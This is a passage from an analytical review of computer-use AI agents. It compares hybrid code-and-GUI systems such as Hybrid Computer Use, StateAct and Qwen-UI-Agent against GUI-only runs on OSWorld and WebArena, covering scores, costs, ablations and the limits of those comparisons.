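None of these systems received the accessibility tree. Intelligence-Indeed Agent is a framework built around a model that the leaderboard doesn't name, and it could run code as well as use the GUI. Its 4.2-point lead over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could therefore come from code, a different model or some other part of the framework. The lead is also less than two standard errors, based on one run of each system.

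The best hybrid system's lead over the best GUI-only system has hardly changed in a year. In August 2025, CoAct-1 was 4.8 points ahead of Agent S2.5, the best GUI-only system. Both were frameworks, however, and the best GUI-only model without one, Claude 4 Sonnet, scored only 43.9%. A single model using only the GUI can now achieve results that used to require a framework.

Some entries use the same model. Pointer Agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 9.4 points higher than the model alone, a gap of about three standard errors. With Claude Opus 4.5, though, three frameworks that could run code scored from 66.0% to 76.3%, and UiPath's Screen Agent scored 67.1% without code. A framework's design can evidently matter as much as whether it can run code.

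Other tests of GUI-only models give similar scores. *CUA-Master* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 86.3% for Claude Opus 5, 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 81.2% for Qwen 3.8-27B, an open model with only 27 billion parameters. It reports 82.8% for the larger Qwen 3.8 Max, while Steel.dev, which tracks published scores, lists that model at 86.1%. Scores for the same model often differ by about 3 points between tests, and roughly a tenth of the tasks contain serious errors, so the benchmark can no longer separate the best systems well.

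### The leading systems on OSWorld 2.0

Three hybrid systems from 2026 divide the work differently. Hybrid Computer Use, which Wang and colleagues built mainly at Microsoft Research, lets one model choose among code, accessibility actions and screenshots. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a Salesforce system whose main agent works in code and passes screen work to a helper. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (MAI-UI Team, 2026) presents a 27-billion-parameter model that Alibaba trained to mix clicks with shell commands.

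The table compares them with official runs, which use screenshots and GUI actions. Steps are model turns per task.

| System | Model | Partial | Binary | Steps | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid Computer Use | GPT-6 Astra | 72.4% | 32.4% | 85 | $10.03 |
| Hybrid Computer Use | Claude Opus 5 | 72.1% | 35.2% | 88 | $22.67 |
| CUA Driver (also a hybrid) | GPT-6 Astra | 68.8% | 31.5% | 94 | $10.05 |
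| Official run | Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 31.4% | Not given | $28.43 |
| Official run | GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.7% | 27.3% | Not given | $13.94 |
| StateAct | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.6% | 26.9% | 155 | About $7.80 |
| Official run | Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | 103 | About $72 |
| Official run | GPT-5.5 | 49.5% | 13.0% | 95 | About $25.50 |
| Qwen-UI-Agent | Its own 27B model | 40.0% | 13.9% | 136 | Not given |

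The scores in the table don't all come from the same version of the benchmark. StateAct ran on the June release and Hybrid Computer Use on the August one, and Steel.dev calls mixing releases the main trap in reading these scores. Steel.dev's tracker also includes partial scores above 75%, so the score in the top row isn't necessarily a record.

### How Hybrid Computer Use works

Wang and colleagues start from a coding agent, such as Codex or Claude Code, that can run shell commands. They add a tool that reads the accessibility tree and acts on its entries, and another that takes screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard. The model decides which to use at each step.

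With the accessibility tool, the agent can send several actions in one call and put a wait between them. For example, it can tick a box, wait until the box shows as ticked, and then press OK. The tool returns a list of what changed, so the agent often doesn't need to look at the screen again.

Switching between channels can cause mistakes. For example, an accessibility action might open a dialog box over the spot the agent is about to click based on an older screenshot. Before each action, the system checks that the chosen control still exists, or that the windows are still where the last screenshot showed them. If not, it blocks the action and has the agent look again.

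Each channel can also supply what the other lacks. In one GIMP task, the agent typed "Square" into a field through the accessibility tool, but the accessibility tree didn't show the new value. The agent took a screenshot, saw the word there, and pressed OK through the accessibility tool.

### The gain with Claude Opus 5

With Hybrid Computer Use, Claude Opus 5 scored 3.75 points higher on Partial and 3.76 points higher on Binary than in the official run, and cost 20% less. This is the study's closest comparison between a hybrid and a GUI-only agent, but the hybrid run also used Claude Code instead of the official harness.

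The gain in Binary is about four tasks out of 108, much less than one standard error. The official score of 31.43% doesn't correspond to a whole number of tasks out of 108, so that run may have left out a few tasks or averaged several attempts. The result is compatible with either a modest benefit from the hybrid interface or none.

The matched comparison was with CUA Driver, another hybrid. With GPT-6 Astra, Hybrid Computer Use fully completed only one more task than CUA Driver and cost almost the same, but made 30% fewer tool calls. Its advantage was larger on Windows Agent Arena, a set of Windows tasks, where GPT-5.4 scored 80.9% with Hybrid Computer Use and 71.9% with CUA Driver, which cost about twice as much.

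### Removing one channel at a time

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the interface and tested GPT-5.4 on the original OSWorld. Each score is the average of three runs:

| Configuration | Score | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Full interface | 65.59% | 28.6 |
| Without screenshots and mouse control | 66.08% | 32.2 |
| Without accessibility actions | 62.79% | 33.3 |
| Without written instructions | 64.00% | 33.5 |
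| CUA Driver | 62.30% | 40.7 |

Removing screenshots and mouse control left the score essentially unchanged but increased the number of steps by about 12%. This configuration was not code-only, because the agent could still press buttons and fill in fields through the accessibility tool. The result therefore shows that GPT-5.4 rarely needed screenshots on these tasks, but not that it could work without the interface.

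Accessibility actions added 2.8 points. All three runs with the full interface scored higher than all three without these actions, so the gain is probably not due to chance variation between runs. It could be smaller on other tasks. Every configuration included code, so the experiment has no GUI-only agent and can't measure what code contributed.

The result may not apply to other models either. GPT-5.4 used the accessibility tool for 80% of its desktop calls, while Claude Opus 5.5 used screenshots and the mouse for 94%, so Claude's performance would probably drop more without screenshots and the mouse.

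The written instructions explain how to choose a channel and call the tools. They cut malformed calls from 17.4% to 1.4%, but the score rose by only 1.6 points. Most of those errors had apparently made the agent take extra steps without causing it to fail the task.

Step limits also affected the results. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 12.9 points higher with Hybrid Computer Use than with CUA Driver, a far larger gain than any of the other three models tested. It reached the 100-step limit on 148 of the 361 tasks with CUA Driver and on 93 with Hybrid Computer Use, and most of its gain came from tasks on which it had run out of steps with CUA Driver.

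### GPT-5.4 with and without the hybrid interface

A later version of Hybrid Computer Use scored 70.13% with GPT-5.4 on 360 tasks, compared with 65.77% for the earlier version on the same tasks. It also used less code, with shell commands falling from 15.1 to 8.5 per task while calls to the accessibility and GUI tools rose from 9.8 to 13.1. The new instructions directed the model to use those tools for all desktop input. The later version had only one run, so chance could explain its higher score.

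Even 70.13% is below the 75.0% that LLM Stats, another site that collects scores, lists for GPT-5.4 on OSWorld-Verified. The 75.0% is probably OpenAI's own result for the model as a GUI agent. The 4.9-point gap is about one and a half standard errors, and the conditions differ, since Wang and colleagues also stopped each task after 30 minutes. Still, there is no sign that the hybrid interface improved on what GPT-5.4 could already do with a mouse and keyboard in a suitable harness.

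### StateAct

Yang, Jian and colleagues argue that a screenshot leaves out much of what matters in a document. A spreadsheet total looks the same whether it is a formula or a typed number, and relevant rows may be hidden or off the screen. StateAct's main agent therefore reads and edits files with shell commands and Python, and cannot use the mouse.

The main agent can hand work to two kinds of helper. One uses screenshots and clicks, and the other operates web pages through code by reading their structure, running JavaScript and clicking named elements. When the main agent reports that it has finished, a separate checker inspects the saved result. The checker has access to the task and the computer but not to the agent's account of its work, so that account can't influence the verdict.

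With Claude Opus 4.8, StateAct scored 6.8 points higher on Partial and 6.3 points higher on Binary than the official run. The Binary gain is only slightly more than one standard error. StateAct also changes much more than the available actions. Removing its checker lowered Partial from 61.6% to 57.5%, a loss of more than half of StateAct's lead over the official run.

Two other tests complicate the case for code. With only a shell and no helpers or checker, the agent scored 45.9% on Partial, 9 points below the official GUI run. When the team gave the main agent the mouse and screenshots and blocked the GUI helper, it scored 51.3%. As in the re-tests of added tools, access to both code and the GUI did not guarantee a better score.

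The main agent called the GUI helper on only 28 of the 108 tasks, but the choice of helper still had a large effect on OSWorld 2.0. Replacing Claude in that role with SFR-CUA, a much smaller model, lowered the Partial score there from 61.6% to 43.2%. On OSWorld-Verified, the same change lowered it only from 81.9% to 81.1%.

That drop is surprisingly large, equal to losing about 20 full tasks. If it affected only those 28 tasks, each would have lost an average of 0.71 points out of 1. More likely, the main agent used the weaker helper on other tasks too, or part of the drop was chance. Either way, the share of steps spent in the GUI is a poor measure of how much the GUI matters.

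On the shorter tasks of OSWorld-Verified, StateAct passed 78.4% and the GUI-only reference passed 77.3%. The MAI-UI Team lists a higher score of 83.4% for Claude Opus 4.8, so StateAct probably did no better there than the best GUI setup for the same model.

Most of StateAct's remaining failures had little to do with the interface. The team reviewed the 79 tasks that did not earn full marks and attributed 38 mainly to reasoning errors, such as a wrong value or a misread instruction. The checker had approved 68 of the 79 because it could detect a missing file but usually not a wrong answer.

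### Why more steps can cost less

StateAct took about 50% more turns than the official run but cost about a ninth as much in total. Each turn cost 5 cents, compared with 70 cents in the official run. Its text replies are probably much shorter than a growing series of screenshots, and each helper starts with an empty history, so the model has less to process at every turn.

The ninefold saving also reflects an unusually expensive baseline. The official run with the newer Claude Opus 5 cost $28.43 per task, less than half the cost of the Opus 4.8 run, and scored higher than StateAct. With Hybrid Computer Use, replacing Opus 5 with GPT-6 Astra cut the cost by more than half and barely changed the Partial score. Choosing a different model can therefore affect cost as much as choosing a different interface.

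Wang and colleagues report two different costs for the same OSWorld runs with the full interface, $2.52 per task in one table and about $0.50 in another, perhaps because only the second includes discounts for repeated input. In both tables, the full interface costs about half as much as CUA Driver.

### Models trained to use both routes

The MAI-UI Team gave Qwen-UI-Agent a single set of actions that includes clicks, typing and shell commands, and let it take several actions per turn. Shell commands made up 41% of its actions on OSWorld-Verified and 55% on OSWorld 2.0. OSWorld 2.0, the longer benchmark, has more tasks that involve merging files or processing data, which suit shell commands.

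Training also changed how the model combined commands with the GUI. In the last stage, the model practiced whole tasks and earned a reward only for the final result. Even so, the share of runs in which it changed something with a command and then checked the effect on the screen rose from 40.2% to 52.4%.

One task shows how closely the routes can depend on each other. The agent had to score at least 100 in a browser game in which a dinosaur jumps over obstacles. The game moves too fast for a model to think before each jump, so the agent wrote a program that read the screen and pressed the key. When the game switched to night colors, the program stopped detecting obstacles. The agent noticed this from the images and rewrote the program. The new version lasted a minute and scored 156.

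Qwen-UI-Agent scored 79.5% on OSWorld-Verified. Yu and colleagues measured 81.2% for Qwen 3.8-27B, which has the same number of parameters and used only the GUI. A small model can therefore reach this level without shell commands. *HybridCUA* (2026) describes another model trained on both routes that improved on its base model, but such a comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of the interface.

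Yu and colleagues come closer to separating them. They trained their own 27-billion-parameter model, CUA-Master, and tested it in three modes:

| Benchmark | GUI only | Shell only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| *WeaveBench* | 6.6% | 11.5% | 43.9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | 5.9% | Not stated | 25.0% |

These are some of the largest gains any study has found for a hybrid, but the test conditions favored it. *WeaveBench* deliberately includes tasks that can be done by only one route, so an agent restricted to either route is bound to fail many of them. The single-route results also came from a model that had learned to use both routes.

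On OSWorld 2.0, the hybrid mode scored about the same as the GUI-only mode but took 43.8% fewer steps. This fits the small or uncertain gains in OSWorld scores in the StateAct and Hybrid Computer Use results. For tasks that the GUI can handle, adding a second interface may reduce effort more than it raises the success rate.

### Browsing agents on WebArena

Browsing agents have also improved greatly on WebArena. In 2025, the best GPT-4o result for a browsing agent was about 55%. In 2026, the MAI-UI Team corrected wrong reference answers and faulty checks, then tested several models in one setup:

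| Model | WebArena success, corrected grading |
|---|---|
| Qwen-UI-Agent | 73.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 69.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.3% |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 59.0% |

The 1.7-point lead at the top is less than one standard error. The team made its own corrections, separate from WebArena Verified, so the scores aren't directly comparable with results on that version. Still, these agents appear to have used only the browser, and the best of them score more than 30 points above the 2024 hybrid and close to the 78% that people achieved on a sample of the original tasks.

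In 2026, Lou et al. and Chow et al. repeated the comparison between browsing and official APIs with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Nobody appears to have published the same comparison with the strongest models of late 2026. Models that already pass about 70% of tasks by browsing may well gain less from APIs than the models in those tests did.

The closest thing to a newer test uses different websites. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) has 300 tasks on 20 self-hosted sites, including a sales database, a photo library and a music service. Browsing agents chose from a fixed list of actions, while coding agents, such as Codex and Claude Code, controlled the browser through a toolset called Playwright MCP. The best coding agents passed 62.3% of the tasks, and the best browsing agents passed 30.3%.

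Those two groups mostly used different models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in both. It scored 30.3% as a browsing agent and 48.0% in the coding harness OpenCode, a gap of more than four standard errors. On tasks with only text and images, the scores were 26.2% and 47.5%, so the gap isn't explained by the two setups' different access to audio and video.

Kerboua and colleagues caution that such differences can't generally be attributed to the model or the harness alone. The coding harness may have helped by running scripts, managing long tasks better or operating the browser more reliably. The gap is therefore evidence that coding harnesses help on the web, but it doesn't measure the value of a site's API.

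These coding agents are hard to place in the usual categories because, like the code-only agent on OSWorld, they use code to operate the same web pages as a GUI-only agent. Microsoft's terminal-only web agent could likewise count as code-only because it sends its actions as code, or as a browsing agent because those actions control a browser.
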